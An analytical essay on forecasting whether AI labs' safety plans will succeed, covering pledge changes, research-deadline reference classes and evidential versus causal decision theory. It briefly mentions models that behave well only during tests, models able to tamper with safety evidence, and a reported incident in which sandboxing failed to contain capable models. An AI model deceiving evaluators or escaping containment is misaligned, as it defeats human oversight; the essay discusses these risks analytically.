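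Anthropic replaced its old pledge with two conditional promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation that worries the company most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but doesn't promise to.

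In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic can reply that it always described the policy as a living document and announced the change openly. Its argument about careless rivals may also be correct, but if so, it applies to every lab in a close race, and a forecaster should expect the next unconditional pledge to be dropped too.

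Companies have done better at publishing documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies began signing commitments that included publishing a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not done so. It adds that IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and that Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. If the twelve companies with published policies are the ones that complied, the compliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. A published framework may still be weak. The Future of Life Institute found that some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

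*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments they had made from 2023 onward. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Eleven of the 16 got zero for protecting their model weights. A company that protected its weights well without saying so would have scored badly, so the scores partly measure disclosure.

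The labs' conduct later in 2026 looks better than their record on pledges. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in the summer while it tightened security, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Anthropic then paused releases of advanced models in November. All three actions came after June 3, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index.

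The three leading labs have all held back at least once, even though they had all weakened their promises to do so. This is evidence in their favor, but it covers only a few months, and OpenAI acted after a security incident had already embarrassed it. A safety plan may require a company to stop for a long time while a rival overtakes it, and no lab has yet had to do that.

Readers also have some reason to discount the institute's harsher judgments. It has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral, a French company that got an F, complained that the grading penalizes developers who release their models' weights and leave safety controls to the customer. These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents.

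### Labs founded to be safer

Several labs began as attempts to do better than the existing ones. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI later that year. Former OpenAI employees who disagreed with its direction founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

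The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't cover Safe Superintelligence, which leaves OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to score. If success means staying out of the race to build the most capable models, all three failed. If it means having better safety practices than the lab they set out to improve on, two of the three succeeded. The index gives Anthropic 2.66 on the American grade-point scale, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. OpenAI is therefore slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, the lab it reacted against, and Anthropic is slightly ahead of OpenAI. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered its grade, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

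Critics think each of these labs made the problem worse by adding a competitor. They argue that the founders' good intentions hardly matter, because a lab that wants to influence AI has to keep up with the others, and that requires money, customers and speed. Stuart Russell, one of the institute's reviewers, says the race has become more extreme and that companies have backed away from promises to release systems only with suitable safety measures.

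The labs answer that abstaining would leave AI to people who care less about safety. Anthropic can also point out that, according to GovAI, frameworks like its own have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman defend competition as a way to keep any one group from gaining too much power, but they also want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability.

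The disagreement is about what would have happened without these labs. If Google had been the only serious developer, it might have moved more slowly, or it might have moved just as fast with no rival to publish a safety framework first. Three labs with a shared history are too little evidence to settle this. Their records do show that a lab founded for the sake of safety can get fairly good grades relative to other labs and still get poor absolute ones, especially for existential safety.

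### Hard research problems with a deadline

Better promises and better founders would not be enough if the research isn't finished in time. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which safeguards that model will need. A lab therefore has to solve a research problem before its own or a rival's models become too capable, and it doesn't know exactly when that will be.

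No standard list of comparable efforts exists. The eight below are well known, had ample support and had a fairly definite target date.

| Effort | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo program | Moon landing by the end of 1969 | July 1969 |
| Smallpox eradication | Ten years from 1967 | Last natural case in October 1977 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | Machines that reason and converse by 1992 | Not achieved |
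| Human Genome Project | Human genome sequence by 2005 | Declared complete in 2003 |
| American AIDS vaccine initiative | Vaccine by 2007 | Not achieved |
| National Ignition Facility | Fusion ignition by 2012 | December 2022 |
| Covid-19 vaccine program | First doses by January 2021 | December 2020 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Control of superhuman AI by 2027 | Disbanded in 2024 |

Three of the eight projects met their target, a success rate of 38%. Two more succeeded late, smallpox eradication by less than a year and fusion ignition by about ten years. The true rate for ambitious research is probably lower, because people remember successes like the Moon landing better than abandoned projects.

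The average also combines two groups of projects with very different results. For Apollo, the genome, smallpox and the Covid vaccine, scientists already knew of a method that ought to work, and most of the difficulty was in carrying it out. Three of those four finished on time and the fourth nearly did. For the other four, nobody knew whether the chosen approach would work, and none met its target. If this distinction holds up, a lab's chances depend mainly on which kind of problem AI safety is.

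The distinction is much easier to draw in hindsight, though. In 1997, an AIDS vaccine could have seemed like the easier kind of problem, since vaccines had already worked against many other viruses.

In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such flaws. Its target date was January 1, 2027, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, about three months early. In April it had reported meeting two other goals, one of which was only to launch some ambitious security projects. Meeting three goals is a good record, but Anthropic chose goals it considered achievable, and it had a technical path in mind for the internal system from the start. The recommendations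 for the most advanced models include showing that a model has no dangerous aims even when it may be able to tamper with the evidence, and nobody has a comparable path for that.

The Superalignment team is the most similar case in the table and one of the least informative. OpenAI announced it in July 2023 with a promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned and the company dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had taken a back seat to products. The team's failure is good evidence of how a company can lose interest in a long research project, but very weak evidence about whether the problem could have been solved in four years.

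### First uses of hazardous technologies

Technologies whose first use frightened people have a more encouraging record. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a Chicago football field in 1942, and nothing went wrong. Physicists calculated before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the next year, and resumed without any known disaster. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but it began operating in 2008 and this did not happen.

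Other first uses went badly. Some early batches of polio vaccine in 1955 contained live virus, which paralyzed about 200 people and killed ten. The first commercial jet airliner, the Comet, had two fatal crashes in 1954 because of metal fatigue. In the same year Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, was two and a half times as powerful as expected and spread fallout over inhabited islands. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

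That makes seven first uses, three of which caused serious harm by accident, or four counting the fallout from the 1945 test. None caused a global catastrophe, but seven cases are too few to rule out a high risk. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 35% each time, all seven uses would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.65 to the seventh power). A risk that high is absurd for most of these cases, but we know that from the physics of the individual technologies, not from the count.

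In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord compares two calculations by physicists on the bomb project. They were right that the atmosphere would not ignite but wrong about how the lithium would behave. Ord concludes that the methods of the time were not reliable enough to risk the world on, though he doesn't put the chance of ignition at 50%, because the physicists had checked that question much more carefully. A lab that relies on a safety case is in a similar position if it can't say how often such arguments have been wrong.

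This class has another weakness that historical research cannot fix. If a first use had ended civilization, nobody would be left to count it, so any record we can examine will lack such a case, whether the past risks were tiny or substantial.

### How far apart the answers can be

Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used reference classes to estimate a prior for AI-caused extinction, a starting probability to adjust in light of other evidence. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class.

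Averaging 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 8%, while the geometric mean, which averages the numbers on a scale of multiples, is about 0.4%. New evidence may not make forecasters agree either. Suppose two forecasters start from these two estimates and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. One moves from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and the other moves from 1 in 6 to 2 in 3. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the first can still dismiss the danger, while the second now expects extinction.

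Comparing reference classes does put some limits on a reasonable starting estimate. A forecaster who starts at 1 in a billion, or at 99%, would have to explain why every class gives a less extreme estimate. Between those limits, the choice of class affects the estimate more than anything a lab is likely to learn about its plan in the next year.

### Whether any reference class is adequate

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash because it has data on many similar drivers. The estimate is good to the extent that future crashes have causes similar to those of past ones. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent, so they see no past events whose causes are similar enough. An analyst could use the extinction of other species,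 or earlier technological revolutions, but the choice and the resulting estimate would rest on intuition. They don't think that theory or the judgment of expert forecasters can provide a reliable estimate either.

They accept that this is a matter of degree. Events in world politics are also hard to classify, yet forecasters still predict them somewhat better than chance. Their conclusion is mainly about governments, which they think shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a number that reasonable people can reject. A lab deciding whether to trust its own plan, by contrast, isn't using the number to coerce anyone, and the people it exposes to risk might reasonably ask why it is so confident without a track record.

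A partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is to consider the parts of a lab's plan separately. The plan depends on several things going right, and some of them are ordinary enough to have a track record. Companies have often made promises under commercial pressure, and scientists have often worked to deadlines. Suppose a lab puts the chance that it will keep its commitments at 50% and the chance that the research will be ready in time at 40%. The chance of both can't exceed 40%, and it is 20% if the two are independent.

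But a plan can break down without a catastrophe following, because the danger may turn out to be smaller than the lab feared. Take the 20% figure, and assume that the lab avoids catastrophe 95% of the time when both parts hold. If it would avoid catastrophe only 10% of the time when they don't, its overall chance of success is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 27%.

If it would avoid catastrophe 90% of the time even then, the overall chance is

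0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 91%.

The records can help with the 20% but not with the difference between 10% and 90%, which depends on how dangerous advanced AI is when the safeguards fail. On that question, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right, and a forecaster has to reason about the technology itself.

Track records are therefore better evidence about whether a plan will go as intended than about whether the world will be all right. The narrower forecast is still useful, because a lab that learns it will probably miss its research deadline has a reason to prepare for that, even if it doesn't know what the consequences would be.

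### What the companies say about their own odds

None of the three plans includes the lab's own estimate of how likely it is to work, which would be useful to know. The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index found that company leaders were talking more openly about existential risk but had not turned this into quantitative safety plans. The key findings of the July 2026 edition don't mention any company's estimate either, and the institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

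Executives sometimes give odds for AI in general. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things would go very badly. That estimate covers every developer and many kinds of trouble, so it can't be converted into a forecast for Anthropic's plan. The company comes closest to such a forecast when it describes individual goals. It had "moderate confidence" that it could build its system for finding flaws in its safeguards, and it then succeeded. If it had written 60% instead, and given percentages for its other goals too, outsiders could eventually check whether it met about 60% of the goals to which it gave a 60% chance.

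### How little independent evidence there is

The results of the twelve companies with published safety policies would not be independent. The policies share a template, the companies face many of the same competitors, and staff move between them. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Leike joined Anthropic after OpenAI's Superalignment team collapsed. If dangerous models learn to behave well during tests, companies that rely on similar tests could all miss the danger at once.

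Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of similar cases is worth. If n cases have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information about the underlying rate as

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent cases. With twelve companies and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. Adding more companies of the same kind would hardly help, since the result can never rise above 1 / 0.5 = 2. The correlation of 0.5 is only a guess, but even at 0.2 the twelve companies would count as fewer than four.

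No lab has completed a safety plan, and the more varied cases in the wider classes can't make up for that. The most direct evidence is about individual safeguards. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors most uses of its models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. If labs published every such failure along with the number of times the same safeguard had worked, forecasters would at least have a base rate for the parts of a plan.

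## Whether choosing a plan is evidence about it

A safety plan may have a poor track record because of the kind of organization that tends to choose it rather than because of the plan itself. In that case, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) can disagree about whether a lab should avoid the plan.

### The two formulas

Both theories score an act by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, where an outcome's utility is a number for how good it is. They disagree about which probabilities to use as weights. Under EDT, the value of an act A is

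V(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(O | A) × U(O).

P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome O given that one performs the act A, whether or not the act helps cause the outcome.

CDT has several formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which each state K is a full description of the relevant things that the agent can't influence:

EU(A) = sum over states K of P(K) × [sum over outcomes O of P(O | A and K) × U(O)].

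The weight P(K) is the same for every act the agent considers. EDT's formula is equivalent to this one with P(K | A) in place of P(K), so the two theories agree whenever the act provides no evidence about the state.

### Two hundred organizations

Suppose 200 organizations each chose between plan A and plan B. Some were careful and others were hurried, and they had been that way long before they chose. Plan A was quicker to set up, so most of the hurried organizations chose it.

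| Kind of organization | Successes with plan A | Successes with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Hurried | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| All | 20 of 120 (17%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |

Careful organizations did better with plan A than with plan B, and so did hurried ones. Plan B has a much better overall record only because most of the organizations that chose it were careful.

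A new organization from the same pool has to choose a plan. It doesn't know whether it is careful or hurried, and we can leave aside whether it could decide to become more careful. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the value of each plan is its probability of success.

Under EDT, the organization should consider what each choice would indicate about itself. A sixth of the organizations that chose A were careful, compared with three-quarters of those that chose B. So

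V(A) = 1/6 × 0.50 + 5/6 × 0.10 ≈ 0.17

V(B) = 3/4 × 0.40 + 1/4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.31

and EDT recommends B. Under CDT, the organization should use the same weights for both plans, because its choice can't change what kind of organization it already is. Of the 200 organizations, 80 were careful, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6:

EU(A) = 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26

EU(B) = 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.19

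CDT recommends A. By its figures, if a regulator had made all 200 organizations use the same plan, about 52 would have succeeded with A and about 38 with B. When they chose for themselves, 45 succeeded, so a regulator who looked only at the overall rates and required B would have caused about seven more failures.

The disagreement disappears if the organization knows whether it is careful or hurried. A careful organization has a 50% chance of success with A and 40% with B, and a hurried one has 10% with A and 5% with B, so EDT recommends A too in either case.

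Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. A difference that holds in every subgroup vanishes or reverses in the population as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021), early Covid-19 data showed a higher death rate among known cases in Italy than in China, although the rate was higher in China in every age group.

A reversal can occur only if the dividing factor is correlated with both the choice and the outcome. The correlation with the choice doesn't need to be very strong. When a sixth of the organizations that chose A are careful, B will have the better overall record if more than a third of those that chose B are. The dividing factor also has to matter a good deal compared with the plan. If even the hurried organizations using A had done better than the careful ones using B, no mix of organizations could have made A look worse.

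### Effective strategies and mere correlations

*Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright 1979) describes a letter from TIAA, a company that sold life insurance to college teachers. TIAA wrote that its customers lived longer on average than those of ordinary insurers, but admitted that buying a policy wouldn't make Cartwright live longer. Owning a TIAA policy is correlated with a long life, but buying one is not an effective strategy for living longer.

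Cartwright thinks that whether a strategy is effective is an objective fact. Spraying oil on swamps helped stop the spread of malaria and burying contaminated blankets did not, whatever people believed at the time. Her test is to hold the other causes of success fixed, see whether the strategy still raises the chance of success, and average the results, weighted by the probabilities of those other causes. She notes that this has the same structure as Skyrms's formula. By her test, plan A is the effective strategy for the new organization, and plan B's better record, like the long lives of TIAA's customers, is a correlation that doesn't show the strategy is effective.

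The result depends heavily on which factors one holds fixed. Cartwright's example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women because it admitted a smaller share of them than of men. When researchers compared men and women within each department, they found that the admission rates were about the same in most departments and higher for women in some. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most of their applicants.

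This was a good defense because applying to a popular department is the kind of thing that causes rejection. Cartwright says it would have been no defense if the difference had disappeared when the researchers grouped applicants by how well they roller-skated. Someone who searches long enough can find an irrelevant grouping that reverses almost any comparison. If plan A had a poor track record, a lab that liked it could keep trying groupings until A came out ahead. That result would be convincing only if there were already good reason to think that the factor the lab grouped by affects success.

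Cartwright wanted to hold fixed every other cause of success, which is rarely possible. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later showed that this isn't necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is usually enough to hold fixed the common causes of the choice and the outcome.

Missing an important common cause can still make the analysis wrong. Suppose the careful organizations that chose A were also richer than the careful ones that chose B. Money might then explain their 50% success rate, and A might be no better than B or even worse. CDT's figures of 26% and 19% are correct only if carefulness is the only important common cause.

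### When the plan itself is to blame

The same table could also describe 200 organizations that were all alike when they chose a plan. In this version, Plan A's tight timetable made 100 of the 120 organizations that chose it hurry. Plan B's timetable was looser, and only 20 of the 80 organizations that chose it hurried.

Hurrying is now an effect of the plan, so holding it fixed would leave out part of the harm that plan A does. The chance of staying careful is one in six for an organization that chooses A and three in four for one that chooses B. CDT therefore gives 17% for A and 31% for B, the same as EDT, and both theories recommend B.

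The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same point with one philosopher's example about birth control pills. In the example, the pills contain a chemical that promotes blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. Comparing only women who didn't get pregnant wouldn't show the pill's overall effect on clots, because it would leave out the clots the pill prevents by preventing pregnancy.

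No analysis of the table could distinguish the two explanations, since both fit the same numbers. Knowing which organizations were already hurrying before they chose a plan would help. Assigning the plans at random would settle the question, because A would do better if the organizations' character was to blame, and B would do better if the plan was to blame.

The truth could easily be a mixture. Suppose that 80 of the 100 hurried organizations using A had always been hurried, and that the plan made the other 20 hurry. Then 100 of the 200 organizations started out careful. Forty of them chose A and 12 of those succeeded, if the 20 that began to hurry did as badly as the rest. The other 60 chose B and 24 succeeded. CDT's calculation becomes

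EU(A) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

EU(B) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

and CDT recommends B. The two plans would be about equally good if A had made only 13 of the 100 hurry.

The causal argument for ignoring a bad record is therefore fragile. A lab can't dismiss a plan's failures just because the organizations that used it were careless or rushed, since the plan may have made some of them so. Anthropic's late round of model evaluations in 2024, for instance, might reflect disorganization at the company or an unrealistic timetable in its policy.

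### The smoking lesion and the tickle defense

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using a medical example. In the smoking lesion case, a gene variant causes both smoking and lung cancer by separate routes, and smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Someone who would mildly enjoy smoking but very much wants to avoid cancer has to decide whether to smoke.

Smoking would be bad news, because it would suggest the person has the gene. EDT therefore seems to advise against it. But abstaining can't remove the gene, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that almost everyone agrees the advice is wrong. Being a hurried organization is like having the gene, and choosing plan A is like smoking.

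EDT's defenders reply by asking how the gene makes people smoke. Presumably it gives them a craving. A person can notice a craving before deciding anything, and she then already has the bad news about her genes. Smoking adds nothing to it:

P(gene | craving and smoking) = P(gene | craving).

The craving screens off the choice, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. Philosophers call this the tickle defense, after the idea of an inner sensation that reveals the gene. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed it in the early 1980s, and Arif Ahmed defended it in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

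Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells assumed a hidden cause can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows them, she already has all the evidence that her choice could give her, so Eells didn't think she needs a literal sensation. Jeffrey's version relies on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation.

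The same defense may work for an organization. If hurried organizations choose plan A because it is quick to set up, a board that notices it favors A for that reason has already learned that its organization is probably hurried. The board learns nothing more by adopting the plan, so it can compare 10% with 5% and choose A.

The board may also differ from the boards in the record. Ahmed stresses that EDT depends on an agent's own conditional probabilities, which needn't match the frequencies in a population. Suppose the board chooses A because it has seen the table and worked out that A is better for each kind of organization. None of the 120 organizations that chose A had seen the table, because it didn't exist yet. The fact that most of them were hurried is therefore only weak evidence about whether an organization that chooses A for this new reason is hurried.

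Ahmed makes a related argument about smoking. Suppose EDT recommended abstaining, and a person knew she would abstain only because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. Abstaining would then show that she follows EDT, which has nothing to do with whether she has the gene. Her choice would therefore not be evidence about cancer, and EDT would have no reason to recommend abstaining.

### Organizations that don't know their own character

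David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, accepted that the tickle defense works for fully rational agents, if being rational includes knowing one's own mind. But he objected that decision theory should also help people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may not be able to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are.

Organizations often don't fully know why they chose a plan. A board's minutes record only the reasons its members were willing to give, and a board that chose a plan to save time may sincerely believe it chose on the merits. Members may also disagree about whether the organization is hurried, and most people rate themselves too favorably.

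An organization has to know itself surprisingly well for EDT to recommend A. Suppose it commissions a review of its own character that is equally accurate for both kinds of organization. The chances of success, given the review's verdict and the choice of plan, are then as follows.

| Accuracy of review | Verdict | Success with plan A | Success with plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Careful | 36% | 39% |
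| 90% | Hurried | 11% | 14% |
| 95% | Careful | 42% | 39% |
| 95% | Hurried | 10.4% | 9.8% |

Even when a review is right 90% of the time, EDT recommends B whatever the verdict, because the choice of plan is such strong evidence of character that it can outweigh the remaining 10% of doubt. EDT recommends A after either verdict only when the review is right about 95% of the time, and few organizations could hope for a review that accurate.

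Huttegger answers Lewis by pointing out that every decision theory is hard for imperfect agents to follow. Using CDT requires knowing what causes what, which can be as hard as knowing one's own mind. He thinks philosophers should compare the best versions of CDT and EDT. That may be the right way to decide which theory is correct, but it doesn't help a board that has to choose a plan without the self-knowledge the best version of EDT requires.

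Eells hoped that careful deliberation would supply that self-knowledge. Skyrms used Newcomb's problem, the choice between one opaque box and both boxes, to show that it might not. An undecided agent regards taking one box as strong evidence that it contains the million, so under EDT she leans toward taking one. As she becomes surer of what she will do, she learns about her own inclinations, and her choice provides less and less additional evidence. Once taking one box makes the million only 0.1 percentage points more likely, the two options look equally good and she has no reason to lean further either way. She remains almost, but not quite, sure that she will take one box.

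Huttegger's solution is for the agent to keep thinking. As long as her choice would still be evidence about the million, she may have more to learn about herself. If she learns even slightly more, taking both boxes becomes the better option. Under this assumption, an agent who follows EDT ends up taking both boxes, as CDT recommends.

He accepts that this fails when hidden factors influence the choice and deliberation can't uncover them. Such an agent lacks what Huttegger calls integrity, because her choice doesn't depend purely on her beliefs, desires and the decision rule she accepts. Many organizations probably lack integrity in this sense. If a reporter who has covered a lab for years can predict its decisions better than its own board, the board doesn't know everything that the lab's choice would reveal.

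Schwarz doubts that a rational agent must know her own desires. Under both CDT and EDT, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility given her actual desires, and she could do this reliably without being able to say what they are. In his second version of the smoking case, the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Someone who lacks the gene but doesn't know it has to decide whether to smoke. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent news, since it would show that she lacks it. Under EDT she should abstain, although smoking would do her no harm and she would slightly prefer it. A careful organization that doesn't know it is careful could likewise choose the worse plan because that choice would be reassuring news about itself.

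Ahmed suggests that such a person would discover her desire while deciding. Schwarz replies that the discovery would come too late, because smoking would still be bad news before she has made up her mind, and once she is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided.

A hidden trait could also affect what happens after the decision. Bas van Fraassen proposed a version of the smoking case in which the gene influences whether people act on their intentions. Similarly, hurried organizations might vote for plan B and drift into plan A as deadlines approach. Ending up with A would then be evidence of hurry even if voting for it was not. Ahmed answers that people can only choose what to try to do, and that trying to smoke is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz agrees on this point. On this view, the relevant record for an organization is how organizations fared after voting for a plan, including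 those that never carried it out.

Even when the tickle defense succeeds, some philosophers find it unsatisfying. Howard Sobel argued that when EDT gives the right advice in such cases, it does so for the wrong reasons. The table supports his view. Plan A is better for both careful and hurried organizations, so an organization that can't affect which kind it is shouldn't have to find out before choosing A.

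### Hedging between the two theories

EDT's supporters can point out that organizations that chose B succeeded almost twice as often as those that chose A, just as people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up richer. CDT's supporters answer that the comparison is unfair. The organizations that chose B did well because most of them were careful, and they would have done even better with A.

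A board that isn't sure which theory is right could take both into account. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that one should hedge by giving each theory a weight and considering how much is at stake under it. They describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which taking one box is strong evidence that it holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, while taking both adds only a stick of gum. Even someone who favors CDT might take one box, since by CDT's standards she gives up only the gum. In a study they and others ran, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT.

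In the example of the 200 organizations, EDT favors B by 14.6 percentage points and CDT favors A by 7. If p is the probability that EDT is the right theory, a board that hedges should choose B when

p × 14.6 > (1 − p) × 7,

which is when p is more than about 32%. A board that thinks CDT is twice as likely to be right as EDT would therefore choose B, though only just. MacAskill and colleagues argue that EDT's stakes grow when other people's choices are correlated with one's own, which could also apply to rival labs.

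Hedging requires comparing what is at stake under two theories that measure the value of an act differently. Treating a percentage point as worth the same under both is natural, but it is an assumption. A board that doubts its self-knowledge may spend its time better learning more about the organization than debating p. If the board became sure enough of the organization's character, both theories would recommend A, and p would no longer affect the choice.

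### Predicting one's own choice

Another difficulty is that EDT's formula seems to require an agent to have a probability for her own choice while she is still making it, because calculating P(O | A) involves dividing by P(A). Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought she can't sensibly have one. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Liu and Price illustrate the question by asking whether someone can believe she is 70% likely to do A while choosing whether to do it.

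One argument that someone can't have a degree of belief about her own choice is based on bets. We usually measure how strongly someone believes something by the odds she would accept, but offering her a bet on her own choice might change that choice. The philosopher James Joyce replied that this is a fault in the measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thermometer can likewise warm or cool the liquid it measures, but the liquid still has a temperature.

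In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi also makes a weaker claim, that a person must treat all her options as serious possibilities until she has decided. Under this claim, she can't be fully convinced in advance that she will choose a particular option, but she can still estimate a 70% chance that she will.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek considers a diner choosing between red and white wine. She may assign probabilities to each choice before she starts deliberating, and Hájek argues that she can still rationally have them while she deliberates. According to Vavova's summary, he argues that the opposing view has absurd consequences and conflicts with mainstream commitments in both epistemology and decision theory.

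The dispute matters less for organizations than for individuals. While a board debates, its staff can estimate the probability that it will choose A, and a board member can make the same estimate about her colleagues. An organization also doesn't need a probability for its own choice to get the 17% and 31% in the table, because those figures come from what other organizations did. It only needs to decide whether its case is like theirs.

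CDT's formula doesn't require a probability for the choice either. An organization that follows CDT can still learn from noticing which plan it is leaning toward. Suppose that it becomes certain it will choose A and has no other evidence about its character. It should then put the chance that it is hurried at five in six rather than 60%. Its estimate for A falls from 26% to 17%, and its estimate for B falls from 19% to

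1/6 × 0.40 + 5/6 × 0.05 ≈ 11%.

Plan A is still the better choice. If A had suited only careful organizations and B only hurried ones, leaning toward either plan would have been a reason to switch to the other, as in the philosophical problem Death in Damascus. Here, leaning toward A gives the organization no reason to switch, and it can adopt A for good reasons while putting its chance of failure at five in six.

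## When every plan you could choose looks doomed

Sometimes whichever option a planner leans toward looks worse than the one she is about to reject. The standard example is Death in Damascus, from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks startled, then tells the man he will come for him the next day. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been startled to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

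Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by supposing that Death keeps an appointment book. Weeks ahead, he writes down the city where he predicts the man will be, and his predictions are highly reliable. The man dies only if he is in that city at the appointed time. Nothing the man does now can change the entry, but his going to either city is strong evidence that Death wrote down that city.

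### What the decision theories recommend

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), the agent values her life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death's predictions are perfect.

EDT recommends staying. The agent will die wherever she goes, so she may as well keep the dollar.

CDT has trouble giving a stable answer. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that she will stay. She should then be 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, which makes staying worth 0.1 × 1,000 = $100 and fleeing worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = $899. But once she notices that fleeing looks far better, she expects to flee, so she should think Death is probably in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. The simplest version of CDT stops before this revision. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes an agent who would normally have had a 0.01% chance of traveling to Aleppo. After Death's warning, she thinks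 Damascus is 99.99% likely to be the fatal city, so she flees, which makes her estimate wrong.

Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius let the agent keep revising until neither option looks better. If p is her probability of staying, this happens when

1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × p − 1,

which gives p = 0.5005. They disagree about what she should do next. Joyce permits either act, while Arntzenius thinks CDT may only settle what she should believe. She dies in any case, and if she flees, she has also wasted a dollar.

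Soares and Levinstein propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to ask what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere it runs. Death predicts her by running something close to a copy of her reasoning. If her procedure led her to flee, Death's copy would have led him to write "Aleppo." She dies either way, so FDT recommends staying, as EDT does.

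The two theories disagree in another of their examples. An honest and accurate predictor writes to a homeowner whose house may have termites and asks for $1,000. The predictor sends such a letter only if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends it. FDT and CDT recommend refusing, because her decision doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

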